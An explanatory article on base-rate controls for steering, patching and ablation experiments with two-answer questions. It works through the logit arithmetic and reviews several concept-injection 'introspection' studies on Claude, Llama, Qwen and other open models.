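# Base-rate controls for steering, patching and ablation on two-way choices

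## Two-way choices, default answers and interventions inside a model

Base-rate controls are checks on a common kind of experiment with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how these models work internally, often want to show that some part of a model represents a particular thing, such as a sentence being true or a request being dangerous. They change that part while the model runs, ask a question with two possible answers (yes or no, A or B), and see whether the answer changes to the one they predicted. If it does, they count this as evidence that the part represents that thing.

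An intervention can also move the answer for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. It may push the model towards "yes" whatever the question, favour the letter B, or weaken a firm "no" to nearly even odds. Such an effect is a default shift, and it would also appear on questions unrelated to the feature. A base-rate control measures how far the answer would have moved regardless of the feature's meaning.

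### Steering, patching and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names for these lists. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. The activations at one position, from the bottom layer to the top, form the residual stream, to which each layer adds its contribution. A final step converts the last activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers, and moving an activation along it often goes with more or less of some feature, such as cheerful sentiment.

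Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. To find this direction, researchers usually collect pairs of texts that differ in whether they show some behaviour, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and average the differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) describes this method in detail. One of its pairs offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week; one text ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one. Braun averaged the differences over 250 pairs per behaviour, multiplied the resulting steering vector by a chosen strength, and added it to the output of layer 13 each time the model produced a token.

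Patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves an activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at the same place with the saved one. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method only tests what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the patch doesn't show where the model handles English.

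Ablation removes all or part of an activation. Researchers set the activation to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or project out a single direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. In most situations they prefer patching to either, because one activation carries many kinds of information and these ablations remove them all together.

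### From scores to probabilities

On a two-way question only two of the scores matter. The logit difference, D, is one minus the other:

D = logit("yes") − logit("no")

Zero is an even choice, a positive D favours "yes" and a negative D favours "no". The logistic function turns D into a probability:

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

A D of 1 gives 73.1% "yes", a D of 2 gives 88.1% and a D of 4 gives 98.2%. Negative values of the same size give these percentages for "no". The formula leaves out all other answers, which is sometimes a poor approximation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He excluded from his statistical comparisons any condition in which the two answer words together had less than 30% of the probability.

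Probabilities are easier to read than scores, but scores better match how the model computes, because the residual stream is a sum. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component of the model can easily add 1 to D, but cannot easily multiply D by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability. They say the same +2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, saw the effect of this in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Their patches at the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

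The starting preference is the value of D before any intervention. It is seldom zero, and it does not always reflect what the question means. Daniel Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. On 3,394 English questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the second of two neutral options 479 times. It answered "no" 1,391 times when he reworded the questions so that "no" stood for that second option, and 1,390 times when he asked "Do you disagree...?" so that "no" stood for the first. Four of the five models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, though he found no consistent lean in German or Polish. The order of the options can have an even larger effect. In Laubrock's data, the untuned version of OLMo 2, an open model, answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with the options in one order and for none with the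 order reversed.

### A push, a rescaling and the part that depends on the feature

An intervention can move D in three ways, and one line keeps the accounts:

D′ = kD + b + e

D′ is the logit difference after the intervention. The constant b is a push of the same size on every question. The factor k rescales the model's original preference, which is unchanged at k = 1 and weaker between 0 and 1. At k = 0, every question becomes an even choice. Only e, the effect the researcher wants to measure, depends on the feature. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) named both alternative explanations for his results on concept injection, which means steering with the vector of a concept such as "oceans" and then asking the model whether it notices anything. His vectors might favour affirmative answers in general (b) or lower the model's confidence in its usual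 "no" (k).

The equation is bookkeeping and not a law. Any single D′ fits it with endless combinations of k, b and e, and nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that a push is equally strong on every question. What the equation does is show how differently the same disturbance can look from different starting points:

| Starting D | "Yes" before | After a push of +1 | After halving D |
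|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% (D′ = −3) | 11.9% (D′ = −2) |
| −0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% (D′ = +0.5) | 43.8% (D′ = −0.25) |
| +4 | 98.2% | 99.3% (D′ = +5) | 88.1% (D′ = +2) |

The push raises the probability of "yes" by about 3 percentage points on the question with a firm "no" and by more than 24 points on the near-even question, where it also flips the likelier answer. If the experimenter records only the likelier answer, the firm question shows no change. A control question with a strong "no" can therefore hide a push large enough to flip a near-even question. Flipping the firm question too would take a push of more than 4, which would raise the probability of "yes" on the near-even question above 97%.

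*Latent Introspection* (2026), another study of concept injection, reports that the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious yes or no answer, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong. Laubrock found a similar limit when he changed the prompt's wording instead of injecting a vector. He told his models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. The higher figure moved the answers towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the answers did not shift because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under either figure.

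Halving D cannot flip an answer, because D keeps its sign, but it makes "yes" more than six times as likely on the firm "no". On questions where the model leans to "yes", halving makes "yes" less likely, whereas a push toward "yes" would make it more likely. We therefore can't distinguish a loss of confidence from a push using controls that all start from a similar "no".

In patching experiments, damage can be mistaken for success. Suppose D is +4 in the donor run and −4 in the run that receives the patch. A patch that merely wiped out the preference would bring D to zero and appear to close half of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem with the logit difference, although it is the measure they trust most, and advise looking at the probability of each answer separately.

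Subtracting the starting preference is an obvious remedy. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) does so for yes-or-no questions, and Joschka Braun defines the size of a steering effect in the same way. But the subtraction gives

D′ − D = (k − 1)D + b + e

which still contains the whole push and, unless k is exactly 1, some of the starting preference too. A vector that did nothing except halve every preference would appear to steer well wherever the model started out against the behaviour, and backwards wherever it started out in favour.

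Estimating e takes more than one question. Suppose two questions unrelated to the feature start at −4 and +4 and end at −1 and +3. The distance between them shrinks from 8 to 4, so k is 0.5, and their midpoint rises from 0 to 1, so b is 1. A target question that starts at −0.5 should then end at +0.75, or 67.9% "yes", without any effect from the feature. If it ends at +2.75, or 94.0%, then e is 2. A researcher without the controls would report a jump from 37.8% to 94.0%, but more than half of that increase comes from the default shift.

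The sum works only if k and b are roughly the same across questions, and Laubrock's results with stated percentages help show how safe that assumption is. Going from 20% to 80% would shift an ideal observer's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. His six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but the shift was nearly the same for every text (the standard deviation across texts was 0.08 to 0.33). After that training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift varied considerably between texts, with standard deviations up to 3.14. A constant b therefore describes the base models well but the assistants rather badly. D also varied more among texts of the same kind in the assistants (by 0.61 to 2.89) than in the base models (by 0.21 to 0.53), so a push of +1 may be much larger relative to that variation in one model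 than in another.

### Response bias and sensitivity

Psychologists met this problem long before there were language models. In signal detection theory, an observer who says "yes" when a signal is present scores a hit, and one who says "yes" when it is absent gives a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well the answers separate the two situations. Response bias is how readily the observer says "yes" in either, and the criterion is the amount of evidence at which "no" turns into "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the textbook formulas to language models, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

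d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is written d′, which is unrelated to the D′ above. A positive c means a bias against saying "yes".

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 |
| Readier to say "yes" | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
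| Better at telling the difference | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

Hits rise from 50% to 84% with either change, and only the false alarms differ between the two. In the terms used above, a push b moves the criterion, while a feature-dependent e that favours the right answers raises sensitivity.

Steering can succeed by moving the criterion. Dong and colleagues fitted a direction to each model's own yes and no answers and tested it on a benchmark for deciding when to call an outside tool. Steering raised Mistral Small 24B's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, lowered its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13, and reduced its accuracy by about three points. Sensitivity stayed steady partly because they chose among steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Stronger evidence comes from four models that they trained to imitate their own steered versions. The criterion moved towards action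 in all four, and sensitivity did not change significantly in any. Where the benchmark had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score, which changes only b, did as well as steering in 19 of 20 pairings of model and benchmark.

A criterion also includes any bias toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues therefore asked their questions in reverse as well ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" meant going ahead. In four of the 16 models, the apparent bias against acting was mostly a bias toward the word "No", while the other 12 were still biased against acting after this check.

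A rescaling fits this scheme less neatly. If the model always gives its likelier answer, a smaller k doesn't change the hit and false-alarm rates. If the model draws its answers at random according to their probabilities, a smaller k moves both rates towards 50%. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a chatbot's output is, divides every logit by the same number and so acts as a k on any fixed pair of answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested over 168,000 trials whether temperature changes only the criterion when models write out answers to factual questions. The measured sensitivity changed too, because a different temperature can produce a different answer, not just different confidence in the same one.

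Interventions set a further trap. When a model has to report whether someone has altered its activations, the hits come from runs with the intervention and the false alarms from runs without it. A plain push then raises the hits alone, and d′ climbs as if the model had detected something. The false alarms that matter here are the ones on other questions, with the intervention switched on, and researchers have several ways of finding them or of testing rival explanations:

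- An unrelated question under the same intervention separates an effect of the feature from a push on all yes-or-no answers, the generic yes-bias that *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) distinguishes from a yes-bias tied to one experimental set-up.
- A matched prior, meaning a control question with the same starting preference as the target, separates the feature's effect from a push or a loss of confidence that a firmer default would have hidden.
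- A swapped answer encoding, in which "B" or "no" takes over the meaning that "A" or "yes" had, separates a change in the meaning of the answer from a preference for a letter or a word.
- A random direction separates what this particular direction does from what any disturbance of comparable size would do, although *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cautions that directions of equal length need not have equal effects.

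## Reports of an injected concept, checked against unrelated yes-or-no questions

Concept injection is especially open to default shifts because an untouched model nearly always answers "no" when asked whether it notices an injected thought, and the researcher predicts a "yes" after the injection. To check for such a shift, Lindsey also asked Claude unrelated yes-or-no questions under the same injections. Other researchers repeated the check on open models, where they could read the logits, and their results were less reassuring.

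### Lindsey's experiment with Claude

For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes". He asked the model to tell him about each word, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. He then told the model that he was an interpretability researcher who could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. The prompt ended by asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

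Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer succeeded if it was coherent, claimed a detection before first mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, with the vector at strength 2 in a layer about two-thirds of the way up. Without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials.

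Requiring the model to name the concept makes the test harder to pass by accident, since a general push towards "yes" would not make it mention volcanoes. But a volcano vector also makes a model more likely to talk about volcanoes, and the two effects together could produce a pass. Lindsey tested one version of this explanation, in which the model says "yes" because that is the easiest way to get to the word. He changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. It evidently was not saying "yes" just to bring up the concept, although a general push towards "yes" could still have produced that answer.

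Lindsey looked for such a push by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose right answer is "no". Half were factual ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half were about the model ("Are you a human?"). Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often than before. Its answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2.

The control rules out a push toward "yes" strong enough to overturn a firm "no", but it could have missed a weaker one because Lindsey reported how often the model said "yes", not the logits. A true false-positive rate of 3% on the detection question is compatible with no false positives in 100 trials. A push of 2 logits would raise that rate to about 19%, but it would raise a "yes" rate of 1 in 10,000 on the penguin question to only about 7 in 10,000.

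In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up. Injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, or about 1.1 logits, but only 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the concept. The question was related to the injection, since "yes" is arguably correct for a model whose activations someone has just altered. Still, most of the affirmative answers gave no evidence that the model had recognised the concept.

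### The 1+1=3 control

*Introspection or confusion?* (2025), a forum post by the physicist Victor Godet, describes an early test that used logits. Godet asked Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, whether it detected an injected thought, and told it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The vector he injected was the difference between the model's activations on a greeting in capitals and on the same greeting in ordinary letters. As a control, he asked "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" under the same injection. He measured the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits on both questions while varying the layer and strength of the injection.

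As the vector grew stronger, the logit difference rose on both questions until the model sometimes agreed that 1+1=3. The pattern across layers was also similar for both questions. Godet saw the same effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with a billion parameters or fewer, and reports a similar effect on the detection question with random vectors.

At a strength of about 6, Mistral answered "Yes" to the detection question and "No" to 1+1=3. A researcher who tried only that strength and recorded only the answers would have concluded that the model had passed the control. The full curves show that the answers differed only because the detection question switched to "Yes" at a lower strength than 1+1=3 did.

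Godet attributes the effect to confusion. In his view, a heavily disturbed model has a logit difference near zero on average, so a logit difference that starts far below zero rises whatever the question is about. In the equation D′ = kD + b + e, this means k falls. However, his control question also has "No" as its default, so a push towards "Yes" would fit the data equally well.

Results were more mixed with other vectors and models. A reader of the post repeated the test on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using vectors made with Lindsey's method. With "sandwich", the answer to the detection question shifted well before the answer to the control question did. With "water", the control answer flipped too. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, gave more clean cases like "sandwich". These are selected examples from a forum comment, but they are a reason not to assume Godet's result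 holds for every vector.

### The same rise on factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) at first seemed to confirm Lindsey's finding in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. With Lindsey's prompt, the model's answers reported an injected thought and named the right concept on 20% of trials at the best setting, but on only 3.3% across all settings. When the researchers asked the model to choose between "I have injected a thought" and "I have not", its best score was 60%, against 50% for guessing.

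The paper's March 2026 revision added factual controls and measured the logits. The researchers told Llama that they might inject a thought at a certain sentence and asked it to answer YES or NO. They tested 10 concepts at 8 layers and 5 strengths, for 400 combinations, and ran the model 4,000 times in all. Without an injection, the logit difference (YES minus NO) was −3.96, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.9% for YES.

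Their measure of success, "adjusted accuracy", reached 97.3% at layer 0 and strength 5, even though the model was still more likely to answer "NO" than "YES". The logit difference rose by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, which put the probability of "YES" at about 32%.

The two figures are consistent only if adjusted accuracy counts a trial as correct whenever the injection raises the logit difference above its starting value. The late-layer results support this reading. Injections there lowered the logit difference by about 0.4 on average and scored about 50%, roughly what one would expect if the difference rose on half of the trials. Under this scoring rule, a vector that added 0.01 to the logit difference on every trial would score 100% without changing any answers.

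Hahami and colleagues used unrelated questions to check whether the model was detecting the injected concept or the injection was just making "yes" more likely on any question. When they repeated the injections with questions such as whether the Earth is flat, the logit difference rose by 3.22, slightly more than the 3.19 on the detection question. The two rises had a correlation of 0.999 across the settings, but it would have been just as high if the detection question had always risen twice as much. The net signal, which is the rise on the detection question minus the rise on the factual ones, is more informative, and it averaged −0.01 logits.

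A constant push b would raise the logit difference equally for both kinds of question, as observed, so the injected thought is not needed to explain the result. A loss of confidence would also produce equal rises if both kinds of question started at the same logit difference, but it could not explain the late layers, where an already negative value fell further.

### Two conclusions from one set of figures

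Hahami, Sinha and Jain used this control again in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a paper on training models to notice injections. In the main text, they report a correlation of 0.999 and a net signal of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits across 40 combinations of layer and strength, and conclude, as before, that a general push explains the whole rise. In an appendix, they give the same figures but conclude the opposite, that Llama's "yes" reflects "genuine sensitivity" to the injection.

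The disagreement arises because the main text reports −0.006 as the difference between the detection question and the control, while the appendix reports it as the average for the control alone, Godet's question about 1+1=3. The paper interprets a value so close to zero as meaning that the control shows no bias.

The appendix's conclusion does not follow even if its label is right. It defines the signal as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". An average of −0.006 would then mean that the model was about equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether 1+1=3, which would be a sign of severe confusion. If −0.006 is instead the change from the starting value, the control barely changed. The main text's plot shows the two questions changing by the same amount at every setting, so the detection question would also have barely changed, leaving no detection to explain.

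A correlation of 0.999 is also odd evidence for a selective effect, which should shift the answer to one question but not the other. The main text's interpretation is therefore right, and it agrees with the rise of 3.22 logits on factual questions in the earlier paper. The appendix describes different layers and strengths from the main text, so the figures may have been placed beside the wrong experiment.

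*Introspection Fine-Tuning* also contrasts Llama with the large Claude models, reporting that this confound was absent in them. Lindsey's control does not establish its absence. He found no increase in "yes" answers, but many of Llama's settings would also have passed that test, because a model that firmly denies that the Earth is flat still denies it after a rise of 3 logits toward "yes".

### A larger rise on the detection question in Qwen

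The logits don't always move together. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Vogel injected the vector only while the model processed the first part of the conversation and switched it off before asking about the injection, so it could affect the answer only through what the model had stored about the earlier text. In Godet's test, but not in Vogel's, the vector acted on the token from which the model produced its answer.

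With a short prompt, a "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. Vogel then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a passage explaining how a model could access its earlier states. With this longer prompt, the same vector raised the probability from 0.76% to 53%. On Lindsey's unrelated questions, excluding those Qwen already answered "yes" more than 1% of the time, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%.

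Vogel describes the change on the control questions as insignificant. In percentage points it is tiny, but a fivefold increase from such a low base is a rise of about 1.6 logits. Converting the reported probabilities to logit differences gives a fairer comparison with Llama:

| Model and injection | Rise on the detection question | Rise on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 0, strength 5 | 3.19 | 3.22 |
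| Qwen 32B, "cat", long prompt | 5.0 | about 1.6 |
| Qwen 32B, "bread", long prompt | 3.5 | about 1.1 |

The published probabilities for Qwen's control questions have only one significant digit, so the shift for "cat" could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4 logits. Even a shift of 2.4 would have raised "yes" on the detection question only to about 8%, compared with the 53% reported. A loss of confidence alone also could not raise "yes" above 50% when the model started from a firm "no". The shift on unrelated questions therefore explains some of Qwen's rise, but not most of it.

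The remaining effect may not be introspection. These controls started at about −11.5 logits and the detection question at about −4.9, and the same push may not be equally strong from such different starting points. The size of the effect also depends on what the prompt says about injections, which a constant push on every question would not explain. When Vogel gave the model false information about where the injection had taken place, the "cat" vector raised "yes" only from 3.3% to 22%, and with meaningless filler text of the same length, "yes" reached 4%. Vogel takes these results as evidence against plain noise.

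### Tasks in which a uniform push cancels out

Another way to deal with a push towards "yes" is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Godet proposed injecting a vector into one of several sentences and asking the model which one. Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences. They wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model had to supply only the sentence number.

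Each number then has a score with up to three parts:

score(j) = a(j) + b, plus e if sentence j received the injection

Here a(j) is the model's existing preference for the number j, and b raises the scores of all the numbers equally. The model answers with the highest-scoring number, so b makes no difference. A loss of confidence divides all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change which is highest either, so it cannot produce correct answers. The preference a(j) could still matter, so the researchers injected the concept into each sentence in turn, which means that a model that always answers "3" is right one time in ten.

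The strength comparison works in a similar way. Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. In the companion experiments for *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, they then swapped the strengths and asked again. A model with a bias of 1.5 logits towards "1" and a sensitivity of 0.5 answers "1" both times and scores 50%. A model gets both right only if its sensitivity is greater than its bias, so the test can miss a weak ability, but a preference for one number does not raise the score.

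Llama 3.1 8B located the injected sentence 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, and picked the stronger injection 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model evidently carries usable information about the injection, even though its "yes" answers to the yes-or-no question had shown no net signal.

The paper's first version shows why the comparison is needed. The researchers asked Llama to classify a single injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong, and reported up to 70% accuracy against a chance level of 25%. Across all settings the success rate was 18.3%, below chance, though incoherent answers also counted as failures. The 70% came from one setting with a fixed strength of 9, for which the right answer was always "moderate". A model that tended to answer "moderate" regardless of the injection could have scored just as well without detecting anything. Varying the strength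 within the comparison removes the advantage of that tendency.

The high scores on the comparative tasks come from injections into roughly the first six layers. When the researchers injected into layers 11 to 20, Llama located the sentence no better than chance. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* reports that the same model scored 16.8% on location and 44.1% on strength, averaged over a wide range of layers and injection strengths. The researchers' explanation is that the model needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3, which carry information between positions in the text, pointed to the correct sentence out of five. The correct sentence number emerged only gradually over the next 15 or so layers.

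Training improved the model at locating injections more clearly than at comparing their strengths. Hahami and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to locate injected sentences, and its average score rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. They report that the ability carried over to comparing strengths, which they had not trained, because the average score on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would score 50% there, so the trained model was on average barely better than chance, although it reached 100% at some settings.

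Locating the injected sentence correctly shows that the model can detect a disturbance, but not that it recognises the disturbance as an injected thought. The sentence may simply look odd to the model, as one full of misspellings would. Godet tried an unrelated question here too, asking which sentence the model preferred, and its choices fell to chance. The injection therefore does not make the model pick that sentence whatever the question. But after a reader had tried other wordings, he also accepted that a model might perceive the injected sentence as "more abstract" or as "standing out".

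The locating task also gives the model no way to report that nothing was injected. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "none" to a list of ten positions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other open models, with the positions labelled by digits, letters or words, in normal or shuffled order. On average, Llama named the right position in 44% of runs with an injection, well above the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. With random directions of the same size, it was right less than 10% of the time.

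Llama's reports that an injection had occurred were much less reliable. With shuffled digits it still found the right position 36% of the time, but it also named a position in 87% of the runs without an injection. With so many false alarms, its naming a position was almost no evidence that an injection had occurred, though the position it chose was still informative when there had been one.

Zou and colleagues traced the two parts of the answer to different attention heads. A group in the middle layers influences whether the model names a position or answers "none", and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it names. When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even when the later heads still supplied the position.

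## Injection reports once the starting preference is taken into account

In Llama 3.1 8B, an injection raised "yes" as much on factual questions as on the question about injected thoughts. In Vogel's Qwen model, it raised "yes" much more on the question about injected thoughts, but the two kinds of question also had very different logit differences before the injection. *Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) tested a wider range of models to see whether the starting preference explains such results.

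### Fourteen open models with an average score near zero

The 14 models came from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Sridharan made vectors for 50 nouns and injected each one at seven depths and five strengths, for a total of 1,750 combinations per model. The depths ranged from about 14% of the way through the model to the top layer. The prompt was Lindsey's introduction about an interpretability researcher, followed by the question "Did you detect an injected thought?", with YES or NO as the only permitted answers. The controls were factual questions whose right answer is "no", such as whether the Earth is flat. This design builds on *Detecting the Disturbance*.

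Sridharan's introspection score, like the net signal in the Llama experiments, is the shift on the detection question minus the shift on the factual ones. Across all models the score averaged +0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Individual models scored far from zero in both directions. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83.

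The average is weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests. If the interval treated the 14 models as the sample, those four scores alone would make it at least seven times as wide, roughly −1 to +1. The published interval must therefore treat concepts or single injections as the sample. It shows that these 14 models happen to average zero, but it is very little evidence of how a fifteenth would behave. Sridharan accordingly calls the result mixed, though largely deflationary.

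Averaging over all depths could also hide an ability that exists at only one depth. In Qwen-8B, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.40 for injections 14% of the way up and 0.996 for injections near the top. The shift on the detection question can therefore differ more from the other shift when the injection is early. Llama 3.1 8B could also locate an injected sentence when the injection was in the first few layers.

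### A pull towards zero

To explain the scattered scores, Sridharan plotted each question's average shift against its starting preference. Questions that started with a firm "no" moved far towards "yes", while those that started near even moved little. In the equation D′ = kD + b + e, this pattern corresponds to a k between 0 and 1. Godet had proposed the same explanation for Mistral.

A pull towards zero can produce a score of either sign in a model that detects nothing. With no push and no effect of the feature, the score becomes

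score = (1 − k) × (D for factual questions − D for detection)

It is negative if the factual questions start further below zero than the detection question, and positive if they start closer. Three of the Qwen models fit this well:

| Model | Starting D, detection | Starting D, factual | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | −25.1 | −25.5 | −0.4 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-8B | −15.5 | −17.8 | −2.3 | −0.52 |
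| Qwen-32B | −2.4 | −8.9 | −6.5 | −2.83 |

In Qwen-32B, injection raised the factual questions by 3.55 logits, or 40% of their distance from zero. The same 40% pull would have raised the detection question by 0.96 logits, but it rose by 0.72. Allowing for the starting preference therefore shrinks the difference between the two rises from −2.83 to about −0.24. The score also fell from −2.09 at the lowest injection strength to −3.56 at the highest, as it would if stronger injections lowered k.

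The same formula limits how much a pull can explain. Since 1 − k is at most 1, a pull could account for Qwen-1.7B's +4.14 only if that model's detection question started more than 4 logits further below zero than the factual questions. Steering also doesn't always weaken preferences. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes steering that favours the answer that was already more likely.

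### The same questions turned round

As long as every question starts at "no", a pull towards zero looks like a push towards "yes". Sridharan therefore repeated the experiment with questions whose normal answer is "yes". "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" The possible explanations make different predictions:

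| | "Is the Earth round?" | "Was this a control trial?" |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards "yes" | towards "yes" | towards "yes" |
| Loss of confidence | towards "no" | towards "no", if the model starts at "yes" |
| Detection of the injection | no change | towards "no" |

The factual question is needed to separate detection from a loss of confidence, because the control-trial question cannot do so by itself. A model that normally denies any injection would shift towards reporting one under either wording if it only became less confident.

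In several models, the injection shifted answers towards "no" on questions whose answer is obviously "yes", which a push towards "yes" cannot explain. Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B had strongly negative shifts on the factual questions. Qwen-235B moved towards "no" on both kinds of question, so it would have looked introspective if judged on the control-trial question alone.

Other models did not fit. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question, as expected from a push towards "yes". Qwen-14B lost confidence in the factual answers as expected, but the injection made it much more likely to say that it was in a control trial. Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on the control-trial question and towards "yes" on the factual ones. Sridharan lists this result as irregular, but a model that could detect injections would also move towards "no" on the control-trial question, even against a push towards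 "yes". One such model out of 14 is weak evidence, especially as the question is odd. Sridharan guesses that mentioning a control trial adds some confusion on top of the general loss of confidence.

When Sridharan pooled results across models and plotted each question by its starting preference, most of these irregularities disappeared. Strong preferences of either sign moved towards zero. That kind of plot needs some care, however.

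### Why change plotted against a starting value tends to slope downwards

The starting value appears on both axes of such a plot, once as D and once inside D′ − D. If D happens to be unusually low, the change looks large and positive. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, recall that many trials of blood-pressure drugs seemed to show the strongest effect in patients with the highest pressure, but that the pattern disappeared under more suitable methods.

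Four invented questions show the problem. One intervention shuffles the model's preferences and another halves them:

| Start | End if shuffled | Change | End if halved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | +2 | +8 | −3 | +3 |
| −2 | −6 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| +2 | +6 | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| +6 | −2 | −8 | +3 | −3 |

After the shuffle, the model is as confident as before, but about different questions. The firmest "no" has still risen by 8, the firmest "yes" has fallen by 8, and the correlation between start and change is −0.71. The correlation is the same for any numbers where D and D′ are unrelated and both have variance s². The covariance of D with D′ − D is then −s² and the variance of D′ − D is 2s², so the correlation is −s² / (s × √2s) = −1/√2.

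In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) address this problem in stroke studies, where the most impaired patients appear to improve most. They recommend comparing the variance before and after. In the example, the ratio of the variance after to the variance before is 1 for the shuffle and 0.25 for the halving. A related check, Oldham's method, correlates the change with the average of the start and end values, which gives 0 for the shuffle and −1 for the halving.

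Neither check is foolproof. Chiolero and colleagues point out that the variance can grow because individuals respond differently to the same treatment, which could hide a real pull. They also describe plotting a separate repeat measurement of the starting value on the horizontal axis. A language model gives practically the same logits each time it reads the same prompt, so a useful repeat would need to reword the question.

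The inverted questions are better evidence than the slope because Sridharan chose them for their meaning, not their measured logit difference. Accidents of wording should largely average out within a group of such questions. In Qwen-8B the obvious "no" questions rose and the obvious "yes" questions fell, so the meaning of the question did have less influence on the answer after an injection. Whether each answer also became less certain depends on the spread, but this doesn't affect predictions of how far an unrelated question will move.

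### One question with two different vectors

Sridharan's mismatch test keeps the starting preference fixed by using the same prompt throughout. The prompt says that the researcher may have injected a thought about "oceans" and asks whether the model detected one. The injected vector is either the one for "oceans" or one for a distant concept such as "masquerades", which is among the five whose vectors have the lowest cosine similarity to the "oceans" vector. If the model can detect what the injected thought is about, the preference for "yes" should rise more when the vector matches the question.

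Sridharan found no statistically significant gap between matching and mismatched vectors in any of the 14 models. In most of them, the gap was positive for only about half of the 50 concepts.

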